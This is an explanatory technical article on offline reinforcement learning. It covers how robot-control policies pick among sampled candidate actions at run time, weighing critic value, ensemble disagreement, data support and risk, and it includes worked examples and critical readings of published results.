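# Choosing among sampled actions at run time: trading risk, return and compute in learned policies

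## How a policy can choose among sampled actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that uses reward signals to train systems to make sequences of decisions. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, without trying new actions during training. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps a situation to an action. Some policies can sample many possible actions for the same situation, score each one, and execute the highest-scoring one. Because this choice happens at run time, designers can adjust how cautious it is without retraining.

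### States, actions and a fixed dataset

A robot arm has to pick up a mug standing behind a bottle. The *state* is the set of sensor readings at a given moment: joint angles, a camera image, and the positions of the mug and bottle. The *action* is the next command to the motors. Each action earns a numerical *reward*, say 1 when the gripper holds the mug and −1 when the bottle falls over. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from that moment on. Rewards are usually discounted, so a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1.

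The data come from earlier attempts by human operators or older controllers. It makes sense to rely on such records because real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and a failure may damage an object or leave the robot stuck (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). Suppose the records hold several hundred successful grasps, about half reaching round the bottle on the left and half on the right. These reaches make up the *support* of the dataset in this state. A command that drives the gripper straight ahead, into the bottle, is an *out-of-distribution action* because nothing like it occurs in the data.

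To improve on the recorded behavior, designers also train a *critic*, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the return following action a in state s. For each recorded step with reward r and next state s′, training pushes Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take next. If a′ does not occur in the data, the critic has to extrapolate, and its error at s′ carries over into the estimates for earlier states.

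Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and showed how much it harms performance. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on fixed data from a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents learned from identical data that only one of them was collecting, and the other did much worse in every trial. In another, the agent learned from an expert's data but soon began choosing non-expert actions whose value its critic had overestimated. An agent that keeps interacting with its environment would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower the estimate, but an agent trained only on fixed data can't make that correction.

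### One action or many

The usual policy for continuous control outputs one action per state. A network predicts the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the robot executes the mean or a sample near it. A Gaussian has only one peak, so if it is fitted to examples of a robot arm reaching past a bottle on the left and on the right, the peak may fall between them, at the bottle. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) call this mode averaging in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*.

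Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, compared methods on a small task in which a car starts between two endpoints and earns the same reward at either. The best action is always full throttle in one direction or the other. Their own method, which selects among samples from a many-peaked model, scored 100. BCQ, an older method that also selects among sampled actions, came second with 88. IQL, a widely used offline method with a Gaussian policy, scored 15.7, but it also reached 100 after they deleted the trajectories that ended on the left.

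A second weakness of the single-action policy is that training shifts it toward actions the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are mistakes. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They started three policies from the same weights, then trained one only to imitate the data and the other two with a critic's guidance. The imitator's actions fell outside a reference region meant to cover 95% of its behavior 6.8% of the time, compared with 16.8% and 31.3% for the critic-guided policies. The critics tended to rate the actions outside the region higher.

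The alternative is to bring the critic in when the robot has to act. A *proposer*, often just an imitator of the dataset, supplies several *candidates*, and a score decides among them. At each decision step, the program runs this loop:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw N candidate actions from the proposer.
3. For each candidate, average the estimates of several critics and subtract λ times their disagreement.
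4. Add w times a measure of how typical the candidate is of the dataset.
5. Execute the candidate with the highest total.

Step 3 yields a *lower confidence bound*, a deliberately low estimate of the candidate's value. Step 4 needs a *behavior model*, which estimates how likely each action is under the dataset. The simplest versions, known as *best-of-N* sampling, leave out both corrections and rank the candidates by a plain value estimate.

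With N = 1, the robot executes the only action proposed. Increasing N changes its behavior without changing any network. Picking at random from the N candidates would be no better than a single draw, so any gain has to come from the ranking. In tests by Lin and colleagues on 30 simulated goal-reaching tasks, a policy trained under the guidance of an IQL critic averaged 47.89% success, while using the critic to select among an imitator's proposals averaged 68.49%.

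### Proposers that turn noise into actions

Selection can find a good reach only if the proposer generates one, so the proposer must represent left and right reaches without blending them. Diffusion and flow models do this by turning random noise into an action over T steps. To train a diffusion model, designers add noise to recorded actions and train a network to predict that noise. Sampling starts from pure noise and runs the network T times. Each pass removes some of the predicted noise, and the common version then adds a little fresh noise. Flow matching, which *Value Flows* (2025) describes as closely related, adds no fresh noise. Training pairs a noise sample a₀ with a recorded action a₁, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the direction a₁ − a₀. Sampling starts at a noise point and takes T short steps in the predicted direction. Some starting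 points lead to a left reach and others to a right one. Many training lines cross at any one point, so the network learns their average direction. One long step can miss because that average changes along the way.

Diffusion policies need 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, compared with one for a conventional policy, according to Nahim and colleagues. A computer can generate many candidate actions in parallel, but the steps for each candidate must run in sequence, which adds delay. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) avoids this delay with a generator that produces an action in a single pass.

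### What designers can change after training

The loop leaves four numbers open:

- The *candidate budget* N sets how many actions the proposer draws; a larger N makes it likelier that the set contains an excellent action, and also an overrated one.
- The *pessimism coefficient* λ sets how many points a candidate loses when the critics disagree about it.
- The *support weight* w sets how much estimated value the selection gives up for an action more typical of the data.
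- The number of *refinement steps* T sets how many successive network passes go into each candidate, with more passes usually giving more faithful samples and a longer delay.

Few systems make all four settings (N, T, λ and w) adjustable. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied N, λ and w on already trained networks; its proposer needs no refinement steps. *Scaling Offline RL via Efficient and Expressive Shortcut Models* (Espinosa-Dice, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied N and T. *ELASTIC* (2026) tested π0.5, a policy for real robots, with one to ten parallel samples at one, five and ten sequential steps.

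T is the hardest of the four to adjust, because the generator has to work at the chosen step size. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues address this by giving their network the step size as an input and training it to make one long step match two short ones. They note that policies distilled into few-step generators gain little from extra steps.

### Three meanings of risk

A policy's caution could protect against any of three dangers, one of which is having too little data. If the dataset contains no examples of reaching over the top of the bottle, it gives no basis for predicting the result of that action, so the support term lowers that candidate's score.

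Value estimates can also be wrong, even for common actions, because a network fitted to finite data makes errors everywhere. The λ penalty lowers the scores of candidates on which the critics disagree, but it doesn't correct an error that all the critics share.

The remaining danger is bad luck. Suppose a fast reach returns 10 nine times in ten and −20 one time in ten, when it knocks the bottle over. It averages 7, while a slow reach always returns 6. With thousands of records of both, every critic will estimate about 7 for the fast reach and about 6 for the slow one, the disagreement will be close to zero, and both actions will look typical. Raising λ or w therefore changes almost nothing, and the robot still takes the fast reach.

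*Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that more data could reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty is chance in the outcome itself. The usual cautious score addresses epistemic uncertainty, in the form of thin data and unreliable estimates. A standard tool for aleatoric uncertainty is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes. Over the worst tenth, the fast reach averages −20 and the slow one 6, so a rule based on CVaR picks the slow one.

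Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, show in a simulated driving task that a planner can need both kinds of protection. A short route across three hazard cells beat a safe detour on average but led to a crash in about 27% of drives. They compared three planners working from a fixed dataset:

- The planner that maximized average reward always took the short route.
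- The planner that optimized CVaR using the observed crash frequency took it too, as long as the data contained no crash: its estimated crash probability was zero, so it had no bad outcomes to avoid.
- The planner that optimized CVaR against every crash probability still plausible given the data never crashed, however few observations it had.

A score built from λ and w would probably fail in the opposite case from the second planner. It would tend to avoid the hazard when records were scarce and take the short route once there were enough records to make the odds clear.

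Other work also separates uncertainty due to limited knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), on autonomous driving, measures disagreement within an ensemble separately from the spread of returns, because a policy with a high expected return may still leave a real chance of an unsafe outcome. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that traditional methods often conflate the two uncertainties or rely on crude substitutes, such as the lowest estimate in an ensemble. Other offline research, including *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), trains policies to suit different attitudes to chance outcomes, so the attitude to risk is set during training.

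### From BCQ to GEM

Choosing among sampled actions by estimated value began as a remedy for extrapolation error. In batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), Fujimoto and colleagues sampled n actions from a generative model of the dataset, used a second network to shift each one by at most Φ, and executed the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the method imitates the data. As n grows and Φ increases to cover the whole action range, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, which maximizes estimated value over all actions. Thus n and Φ control the balance between imitating the data and maximizing value. They also affect training, because BCQ uses the same selection procedure to compute the critic's targets.

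Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, dropped the shifting network. They argued that it was unnecessary given an accurate behavior model and enough samples, and they provided theorems on how much is lost when the number of samples, N, is finite. They also wrote the rule for combining critics at run time as a separate function, which could differ from the rule used in training. Their rule mixed the lowest and highest estimates, and they listed the mean and optimistic estimates among the alternatives. In nearly all their experiments, however, they took the lowest estimate at run time, as in training.

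Later methods used diffusion models to propose actions. SfBC ("selecting from behavior candidates"), by Chen and colleagues, generates actions in 15 diffusion steps and picks one at random with weights proportional to exp(αQ). At α = 0 this is imitation, and as α grows it approaches a greedy choice. In *IDQL*, Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) trained the critic without the diffusion model and combined the two only when the policy acts. They also tried weighted sampling but found that taking the highest-valued candidate tended to work better. They warned that diffusion models can produce outliers, which a critic may overvalue. To address this, they improved the proposer network, but their selection rule had no term for how well the data supported an action.

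In GEM, Wang and colleagues combined average value, critic disagreement and support in one score with adjustable weights. They measured support with a behavior model separate from the proposer, because using the proposer to score its own candidates would count whatever it produced as typical.

Researchers still disagree about whether the extra terms are necessary. Lin and colleagues rank an imitator's proposals by the critic's value alone and report good results even with a plain Q-learning critic. They argue that tuning N can replace most methods for controlling out-of-distribution actions, because the proposals already lie close to the data. They concede that a larger N also makes the choice more vulnerable to ranking errors and weakly supported actions, which λ and w are meant to limit.

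## Choosing the model that proposes the candidates

Selection can return only actions that the proposer generates, so the choice of proposer limits every later step. Actions that the proposer rarely generates are available in principle, but finding one may take very many draws.

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a toy problem in which actions are points in a plane, the best action is (0, 0), and value falls with the squared distance from it. The 10,000 recorded actions scatter around (2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A proposer that copied this distribution exactly would land within 0.5 of the best action about once in 370 draws. Even a perfect critic could therefore find such an action among 16 draws only about 4% of the time, and among 1,024 draws about 94% of the time.

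Designers can accept that limit or train the proposer to favor actions the critic rates highly, so that good actions come up more often. This training also carries the critic's mistakes into the proposals.

### Training a proposer with or without the critic

An imitator learns only from recorded states and actions, without rewards or value estimates, so it reproduces good and bad behavior about as often as each occurs in the data.

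Critic-guided training takes two main forms. *Weighted cloning* also imitates recorded actions, but weights each one by exp(α(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where V(s) is the estimated value of the state and α sets how strongly the weights favor better actions. *Behavior-constrained policy gradient* shifts the policy's own actions in the direction that raises Q, while an imitation term pulls them toward the data.

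*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared weighted cloning and the policy gradient with a third method, which samples actions from an imitator and takes the one with the highest estimated value. All three used the same critics, across eight environments and 7,744 training runs. The policy gradient almost always did best, sampling from an imitator came second, and weighted cloning was often far behind.

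Park and colleagues offer several reasons for the weakness of weighted cloning. It can produce only actions within the convex hull of the recorded ones, whereas a policy gradient can move slightly beyond it. A few large weights can also dominate training, so that the policy learns from a small part of the data. For example, a record with weight e^10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e^2.

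The policy gradient also has a weakness. In the toy problem above, TD3+BC, a standard method of this type, settled on an action between the center of the data and the best action, whichever of three imitation terms it used, because the imitation term pulls the policy toward the center. Selecting among an imitator's samples adds no such pull, so it can return an action from the edge of the data if one is sampled.

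### An imitator against a critic-trained policy

Lin and colleagues argue for using an imitator to propose the candidates. They trained a flow-matching imitator for a million steps and froze it, then trained a critic for another million and used it only to rank proposals. They mainly compared this method with FM-IQL, which trains a flow policy under the guidance of an implicit Q-learning (IQL) critic and executes a single action. IQL fits its critic using only recorded actions. They used 30 tasks from six simulated environments, including mazes, ball games and object manipulation.

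Most of the ranked imitator's 68.49% average success came from the critic's ranking, since the imitator averaged only about 14% without it. The ranked imitator beat FM-IQL by about 21 points on average, but its lead varied widely by task. On Puzzle-4x4, where a robot arm presses buttons on a grid, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 28% for FM-IQL, and this task accounts for about 9 of the 21 points. On AntMaze-Large, a maze for a four-legged robot, it led by only 34% to 31%.

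The size of the gain also depended on the critic. With a critic called TRL, which estimates the value of distant goals by chaining shorter stretches, the original policy averaged about 51% and the ranked imitator about 57%. Lin and colleagues picked the best of six values of N for each task from evaluation results, which somewhat inflates the ranked imitator's scores. With the IQL critic, the best value in four of the 30 tasks was N = 1, which means no selection.

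Critic-guided training can still do much better than ranking an imitator's samples. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), one of their baselines, trains a policy and its own type of critic. It reached 88% on AntMaze-Large, compared with 34% to 49% for the ranked imitator, depending on the critic. The two methods use different critics, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the proposer.

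Lin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on Puzzle-4x4, ranking proposals from both an imitator and FM-IQL. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Proposer | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Critic-trained policy | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |

With a single draw, the imitator never solved the puzzle, while the critic-trained policy solved it about a third of the time. The imitator needed two draws to reach that rate, and four to match the critic-trained policy's result with two. At small N, training the policy with the critic therefore helped about as much as doubling the number of candidates. The critic-trained policy did better up to N = 4, but the imitator did better from N = 8. For this task, the critic-trained policy is the better choice when only a few draws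 are possible.

It is less certain which proposer has the higher peak. The imitator peaks at 78.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, and the critic-trained policy at 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 10.6, so the two ranges overlap. The critic-trained policy's peak is at N = 8 in the paper's text but at N = 4 in its table, where the score at N = 8 is 64.9%. Lin and colleagues interpret the decline after the peak as a sign that critic errors had distorted the policy. The evidence for that is weak, because the scores after the peak fall, rise and fall again, all within about one standard deviation of it.

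Their drift experiment on AntSoccer-Arena, described earlier, gives more direct evidence of distortion. The policy trained by weighted cloning had the largest share of actions outside the imitator's reference region, at 31.3%, nearly twice the share for the policy trained to maximize Q with an imitation term. To draw the region, they reduced each action to two coordinates, fitted a density to 500 of the imitator's actions and set the boundary using another 500.

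Lin and colleagues caution that this is not a formal test for out-of-distribution actions. An action outside the region may still resemble something in the data. Weighted cloning is supposed to make rare, good actions common, so some of the 31.3% could be such actions. The experiment shows that critic-guided training moved the policies far from imitation on one task, but not how much of that movement was harmful.

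### Ranking a policy that has already learned from the critic

Selection helps only if the candidates differ in value. If the critic's scores for a set of candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 16 will score about 1.8σ above the average. If the scores for an imitator's reaches for the mug have σ = 2, selection raises the estimated return by about 3.5 points. If training has already moved every proposal close to the action the critic scores highest, σ might be 0.1, and selection adds less than 0.2 points. Differences that small may be mostly error, and a critic that misled the policy during training will make the same mistakes when it ranks the proposals.

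Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) found similar gains in *OGPO* when they fine-tuned generative policies for robot manipulation online, meaning that the simulated robot kept making new attempts during training. For each state, their method samples a group of actions, then makes those the critic scores above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Adding best-of-N at run time brought only marginal gains, and could make success rates fluctuate more when the critic was inaccurate. Continuing to imitate successful attempts helped much more than best-of-N, which Patil and colleagues recommend leaving out when computation is limited.

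The paper also examines how a policy's proposals differ from each other, using 64 actions sampled from each of several policies at two moments in a tool-hanging task. By the end of training, the fine-tuned policy's proposals varied mainly in directions in which the critic's estimate hardly changed, so ranking them is not much better than picking one at random.

This doesn't hold for every critic-trained policy. In the Puzzle-4x4 table, ranking more than doubled the success of one such policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also train a policy to raise the critic's estimate while imitating the data, then rank its samples with the same critic, and they report that performance improves with more computation at run time. This is probably because offline methods have to keep the policy close to the data, so its proposals still differ enough in value for ranking to help. Online training can move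 the policy further toward actions the critic rates highly, because new attempts expose the critic's errors.

Designers can check whether ranking is likely to help before they generate extra candidates. If the critic's scores for a typical set of proposals differ by less than the critics in an ensemble disagree with one another, the scores give little basis for ranking the proposals.

### Keeping the imitator but improving its proposals

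Two recent methods make good proposals more common without training a policy to maximize the critic's estimate. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, bring in the critic while the imitator is generating an action. They argue that best-of-N can become prohibitively expensive when actions have many dimensions. Their method, Q-guided flow, adds three operations to each refinement step:

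1. Extrapolate from the unfinished action to an estimate of the finished one, using a single long step.
2. Find the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest at that estimate.
3. Add a multiple of that direction to the flow's next step.

The extrapolation is necessary because the critic was trained only on finished actions, and its slope at a half-finished action can point the wrong way. Zhou and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier run-time methods on benchmarks with high-dimensional actions and performs close to the best methods that train the policy with a critic.

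The drawback is that the critic again shapes the proposals, which is why Lin and colleagues distinguish this approach from their own. Strong guidance makes the proposals follow the imitation model less closely and can produce actions unlike those in the data. But designers can reduce the guidance afterwards, which they can't do with a policy's training.

*Generative Value Classifier* (2026) improves the proposer by adding to its training data. Its only policy is an imitation flow, and a critic picks the best of N samples at each decision. When training moves from offline to online, the flow also imitates the actions collected during new attempts. Because the critic selected those actions, the flow gradually learns to propose actions the critic scores highly. This method requires new attempts, so a system limited to a fixed dataset cannot use it.

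### Proposals with more than one peak

A single-peaked policy can blend two good actions into a bad one, which is called mode averaging. This can happen whether the policy is trained by imitation or with a critic. Suppose the sideways part of a reach averages −1 for reaches to the left of the bottle and +1 for reaches to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. A single Gaussian fitted to an equal mix of both has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.02. About 38% of its samples fall within 0.5 of the center, where the bottle stands, compared with fewer than 1% of the recorded reaches.

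Drawing many candidates helps, because about one sample in five still lands within 0.2 of −1 or +1, so 16 draws will almost always include a good reach. But the critic then has to reject the reaches in between, and it was trained on almost no examples of them.

In GEM, Wang and colleagues give the proposer several peaks by using a mixture of Gaussians. For each state, a network outputs the mean of each Gaussian and the probability of choosing it. To draw a candidate, the program picks a Gaussian at random according to these probabilities and samples from it.

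Training alternates between calculating how likely each component is to have produced a recorded action and moving the components toward that action in proportion to those likelihoods. A left reach therefore mainly moves the component that already covers left reaches, so the peaks stay apart. GEM also weights each action by the critic's estimate of its advantage over the average for its state. The weight grows exponentially with that advantage, up to a cap, which makes GEM's actor a form of weighted cloning. A small bonus discourages the network from relying on one component.

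GEM also adds one deterministic candidate, the *anchor*, which is the mean of the most probable component. It ensures that the set contains at least one central action even if the random draws are poor. Averaging all the components instead could put the anchor at the bottle.

Wang and colleagues report that the full mixture fitted the recorded actions better than its most probable component alone in all 18 of their datasets, which they offer as evidence that modeling the data requires several peaks. The comparison favors the mixture, because each component learned to cover only its share of the actions. It would be fairer to compare the mixture with a separate Gaussian fitted to all of them.

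Their ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, test the parts of the proposer more directly. At N = 1024, the full system had an average normalized score of 76.88. The table shows how three changes affected that score.

| Change to GEM | Mean change in score | Standard deviation across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Draw candidates from the behavior model | +3.03 | 20.58 |
| Use a single-mode actor | −1.19 | 10.30 |
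| Remove the anchor | +0.15 | 2.32 |

With 18 tasks, these spreads imply standard errors of about 4.9, 2.4 and 0.5 points. Each is larger than the corresponding change, so none of the three results establishes whether the change helps or hurts on average.

Drawing candidates from the behavior model replaces a critic-trained proposer with an imitator, the same choice that Lin and colleagues studied. The effect was close to zero for the nine running and hopping tasks, but averaged about −7 points for the six AntMaze tasks and about +17 for the three Maze2D tasks. The unweighted average of the 18 listed changes is about +0.3, and would be about −1.9 without one task, maze2d-large. That task gained 38.54 points, but the full system's score on it had a standard deviation of 45.58 across three training runs. The results therefore don't show that either proposer is better.

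The single-mode actor did worse in 13 of the 18 tasks, usually by less than five points, but gained 23.53 points in one. This is weak evidence for using several peaks, and the difference may have little to do with averaging. The variant's selected actions were about as close to the behavior model's nearest peak as the full system's (an average distance of 0.269, compared with 0.273). Either the variant proposed few actions between peaks or the scoring rule rejected them. A single mode might do more harm in a system with fewer candidates or a weaker support term.

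Removing the anchor at N = 1024 takes away one of 1,025 candidates. The anchor should matter most when the system draws only a handful of candidates, and the ablation doesn't cover that case.

The choice between a mixture and a flow may therefore depend on practical differences. A mixture produces all its candidates after one network pass and gives an exact likelihood for any action. A flow can represent more complicated distributions but needs several passes, and Zhou and colleagues note that its likelihood can't be evaluated exactly. Designers who choose a flow can still score candidates by their support if they fit a separate mixture to the data, as GEM does for its own actor.

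## Scoring candidates for value and for support

Choosing among the proposer's candidates requires a single score that combines estimated return and support. The two have different units, so the choice depends on how the score puts them on a common scale.

### The parts of GEM's score

For a state s and a candidate a, Wang and colleagues compute:

score(s, a) = mean(Q) − λ · std(Q) + w · z(log μ(a | s))

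The mean and standard deviation are computed across the ensemble of critics. If the critics disagree more when their errors are larger, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean offsets the tendency to select overrated candidates.

With two critics, the standard deviation is half the gap between their estimates, so λ = 1 gives the lower estimate and λ = 2 gives a value below both. GEM uses the lowest estimate during training and the form with adjustable λ only at run time.

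The support term starts from μ(a | s), the probability density that the behavior model assigns to the action. Its logarithm turns ratios into differences: a candidate whose log-density is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times less dense in the data. Standardizing then compares each candidate with the others proposed in the same state:

z(a) = (log μ(a | s) − m) / σ

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-densities over the candidate set, including the anchor. A candidate with z = 1 is one standard deviation more typical than the average candidate, so w is the amount of estimated return that offsets one standard deviation of typicality. In GEM's benchmark runs, w starts each episode at 1 and falls gradually to a final value.

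### Why a separate model judges support

GEM's actor is also a mixture of Gaussians, so it could supply a density without extra compute, but that density would be skewed because training gives more weight to actions the critic rates highly. Suppose 2% of the recorded reaches for the mug pass very close to the bottle, and their ratings give them 20 times the weight of the others. They would then make up about 29% of the actor's proposals, and would appear common under its density.

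An idealized version of the training shows what goes wrong. A perfectly flexible actor trained with weights exp(α(Q − V)) would satisfy:

log π(a | s) = log μ(a | s) + α(Q(s, a) − V(s)) − constant

Using log π as the support term would thus add the critic's value to the score a second time. Without standardization, an action that the critic overrates by 1 point would gain 1 + wα points. Wang and colleagues call this problem self-certification and avoid it by fitting the behavior model only to the recorded actions.

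An imitator that scores its own samples has a milder version of the problem. Its density contains no value estimates, but if it wrongly assigns some density to actions between the left and right reaches, it will both sample those actions and score them as plausible. The GEM variant that draws candidates from the behavior model can make this error.

In GEM, the means and probabilities of the behavior model's Gaussians depend on the state, but their widths don't. This makes it harder to represent data that are tightly clustered near the bottle and loosely spread elsewhere. The model also estimates the density of an action given the state, so it can assign a high density to an action even in a state unlike any in the dataset.

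### Four candidates under five settings

Suppose the proposer supplies four reaches. Their log-densities average −4 and have a standard deviation of about 3.54, which gives the z values below.

| Candidate | Critic mean | Disagreement | Log-density | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.85 |
| B | 11 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.57 |
| C | 12 | 1.0 | −3 | 0.28 |
| D | 14 | 2.5 | −10 | −1.70 |

D has the highest estimated return, but its estimates vary widely between critics and the data contain almost no similar actions. The choice moves from D to A as the settings become more cautious.

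| λ | w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 12.00 | 14.00 | D |
| 1 | 0 | 9.80 | 10.50 | 11.00 | 11.50 | D |
| 1 | 0.4 | 10.14 | 10.73 | 11.11 | 10.82 | C |
| 2 | 0.4 | 9.94 | 10.23 | 10.11 | 8.32 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 11.30 | 11.13 | 10.57 | 5.61 | A |

Setting λ to 1 cuts D's lead over C from 2 points to 0.5, and any w above about 0.25 then removes it. With no support term, C overtakes D once λ passes 1.33. Raising either λ or w can put C ahead here because D is both disputed and rare.

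If the critics' disagreement about D were only 0.2, however, D would score 13.8 with λ = 1, and another candidate would win only if w exceeded 1.4.

### What standardization does to the choice

Wang and colleagues prove that z stays the same under two changes to the log-densities. The first is a shift. If every log-density rises by a constant c, the mean m also rises by c and the standard deviation σ doesn't change, so:

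(log μ + c − (m + c)) / σ = (log μ − m) / σ

The second is a change of scale. If every log-density is multiplied by a positive number k, both m and σ are multiplied by k, and k cancels:

(k · log μ − k · m) / (k · σ) = (log μ − m) / σ

The program never divides by less than 10⁻⁶, so scale invariance fails only when the log-densities are almost identical.

Standardizing the log-densities affects the choice only through the change of scale, because adding the same constant to every candidate's score never changes which one is highest. Ranking by w · z gives the same order as ranking by (w/σ) · log μ, so the effective weight on raw log-density varies from state to state. In the example, σ = 3.54 and w = 0.4, so one unit of log-density is worth about 0.11 points of return.

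Both invariances also discard information that a cautious system might want. If all four log-densities were 50 lower, candidate A would still have z = 0.85 and the table of choices would stay the same, although every candidate would be far outside the data. The score measures support relative to the other candidates, so it can't be used to detect that the whole set is poorly supported. That requires a separate check on the raw log-density, such as a minimum below which the system falls back on another controller.

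Scale invariance can exaggerate small differences in the same way. In the original set, the behavior model gives A about 8,100 times the density of D. If the log-densities were −1.00, −1.01, −1.02 and −1.09, A would be only 9% denser than D, but the z values and the penalties would be the same. With two candidates, z is always +1 for one and −1 for the other, however small the gap. When GEM chose between its anchor and a single sample, the chosen action's z averaged 0.92, so GEM chose the more typical action about 96% of the time.

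Relative scoring also lets a losing candidate affect which candidate wins. At λ = 1 and w = 0.5, C wins with D in the set. If the proposer had not drawn D, C's z would drop from 0.28 to −1.22, so C would no longer look typical, and B would win by 10.50 to 10.39. Larger candidate sets reduce this effect because a single extreme draw has less influence on m and σ.

The value terms are not standardized, so the effect of w depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward in the example by 10 makes the critic means and disagreements ten times larger but leaves z unchanged. At λ = 1 and w = 0.4, the choice then goes back from C to D. The effect of λ does not depend on the units, because the mean and the standard deviation grow together.

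One remedy is to divide the value terms by a typical value for the task. In *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) do something similar during training, dividing the weight on the critic's estimate by the average size of the estimates. Designers could apply the same division to GEM's score, using an average over the dataset so that the divisor doesn't change with each candidate set.

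### Standardized and raw support compared

Wang and colleagues tested the same trained networks with standardized and raw log-densities, drawing 1,024 candidates per decision. The table gives the score with standardization minus the score without it.

| Task | Difference | Standard deviation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | +47.69 | 38.87 | 3 |
| maze2d-umaze | +24.60 | 17.96 | 3 |
| maze2d-large | +10.56 | 6.06 | 3 |
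| antmaze-medium-play | +19.89 | 25.51 | 2 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | +9.76 | not given | 1 |
| antmaze-large-play | +5.00 | 1.41 | 2 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | +3.81 | 19.59 | 2 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| antmaze-umaze | −1.12 | 6.91 | 2 |
| Nine locomotion tasks | −0.14 to +1.45 | 0.05 to 0.59 | 3 each |

Standardization helped in all three Maze2D tasks, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain. On maze2d-medium, the standard error is about 22 points. The locomotion tasks reveal little about either version, because removing the support term changes their scores by less than two points.

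The comparison also gives standardization an advantage, because both versions used the schedule for w that Wang and colleagues had chosen for the standardized score. Without the division by σ, that schedule weights support differently, and nobody retuned it. The results show that a weight chosen for one scale can fail badly on another, but not that standardized support beats raw support when each has its own best weight. Wang and colleagues say they are not claiming that standardization always wins.

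### When critics agree and are still wrong

The λ penalty works only if the critics disagree where they are wrong. GEM's training does little to produce such disagreement, because every critic trains toward the same target, r + γV(s′), where V is a separate network that estimates the value of the next state. If V overestimates a state by 5 points and γ = 0.99, every critic learns to overestimate the action leading there by about 4.95 points, and their disagreement stays close to zero.

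The critics still start from different random weights, so they can diverge on actions far from the data, where no training target constrains their estimates. In GEM, λ therefore works partly as a second support term and protects less against errors in the value of common actions.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied what happens when critics share a cautious target. They compared two ways of training an ensemble, where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state:

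- **Independent targets:** critic i trains toward r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), using only its own estimate.
- **Shared targets:** every critic trains toward r + γ(mean(Q(s′, a′)) − std(Q(s′, a′))).

Both methods subtract the standard deviation again when they use the trained critics. With independent targets, each critic's own errors propagate back from later states to earlier ones, so the spread among the critics at an early state reflects uncertainty about everything that may follow.

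Their theorem covers infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. Let e be the part of a critic's estimates that comes from its random starting weights, and let B be the matrix that carries values back along the recorded steps. The amounts subtracted are:

- **Independent targets:** √E[(Be)²]
- **Shared targets:** B√E[e²]

Shared targets can produce a bonus when B has negative entries, but independent targets never do, because their penalty is a root of averaged squares and can't be negative. Suppose the row of B for one action has entries 1 and −0.8, and the corresponding parts of e are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. Shared targets give a penalty of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which raises the estimate by 0.3. Independent targets give a penalty of √(0.25 + 0.64), or about 0.94.

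Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small simulations with linear critics and random data to see whether this happens outside hand-picked cases. They discarded runs in which training could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, at least one action received a bonus instead of a penalty.

They also compared the methods on standard benchmarks, using code that differed by only two lines. In the AntMaze tasks, shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 critics, while independent targets beat the best earlier results. On locomotion tasks, a shared target based on the lowest estimate did as well as independent targets with four critics, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. A shared target based on the mean minus the standard deviation did worse than a single critic.

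These results don't transfer directly to GEM. GEM fits its target V(s′) using recorded actions, whereas the targets in the theorem evaluate the policy's own actions, which may be out of distribution. GEM also scored 78.33 on antmaze-medium-play, so a shared target can still work in these mazes. Even so, the critics' disagreement doesn't capture any error in V that affects them all.
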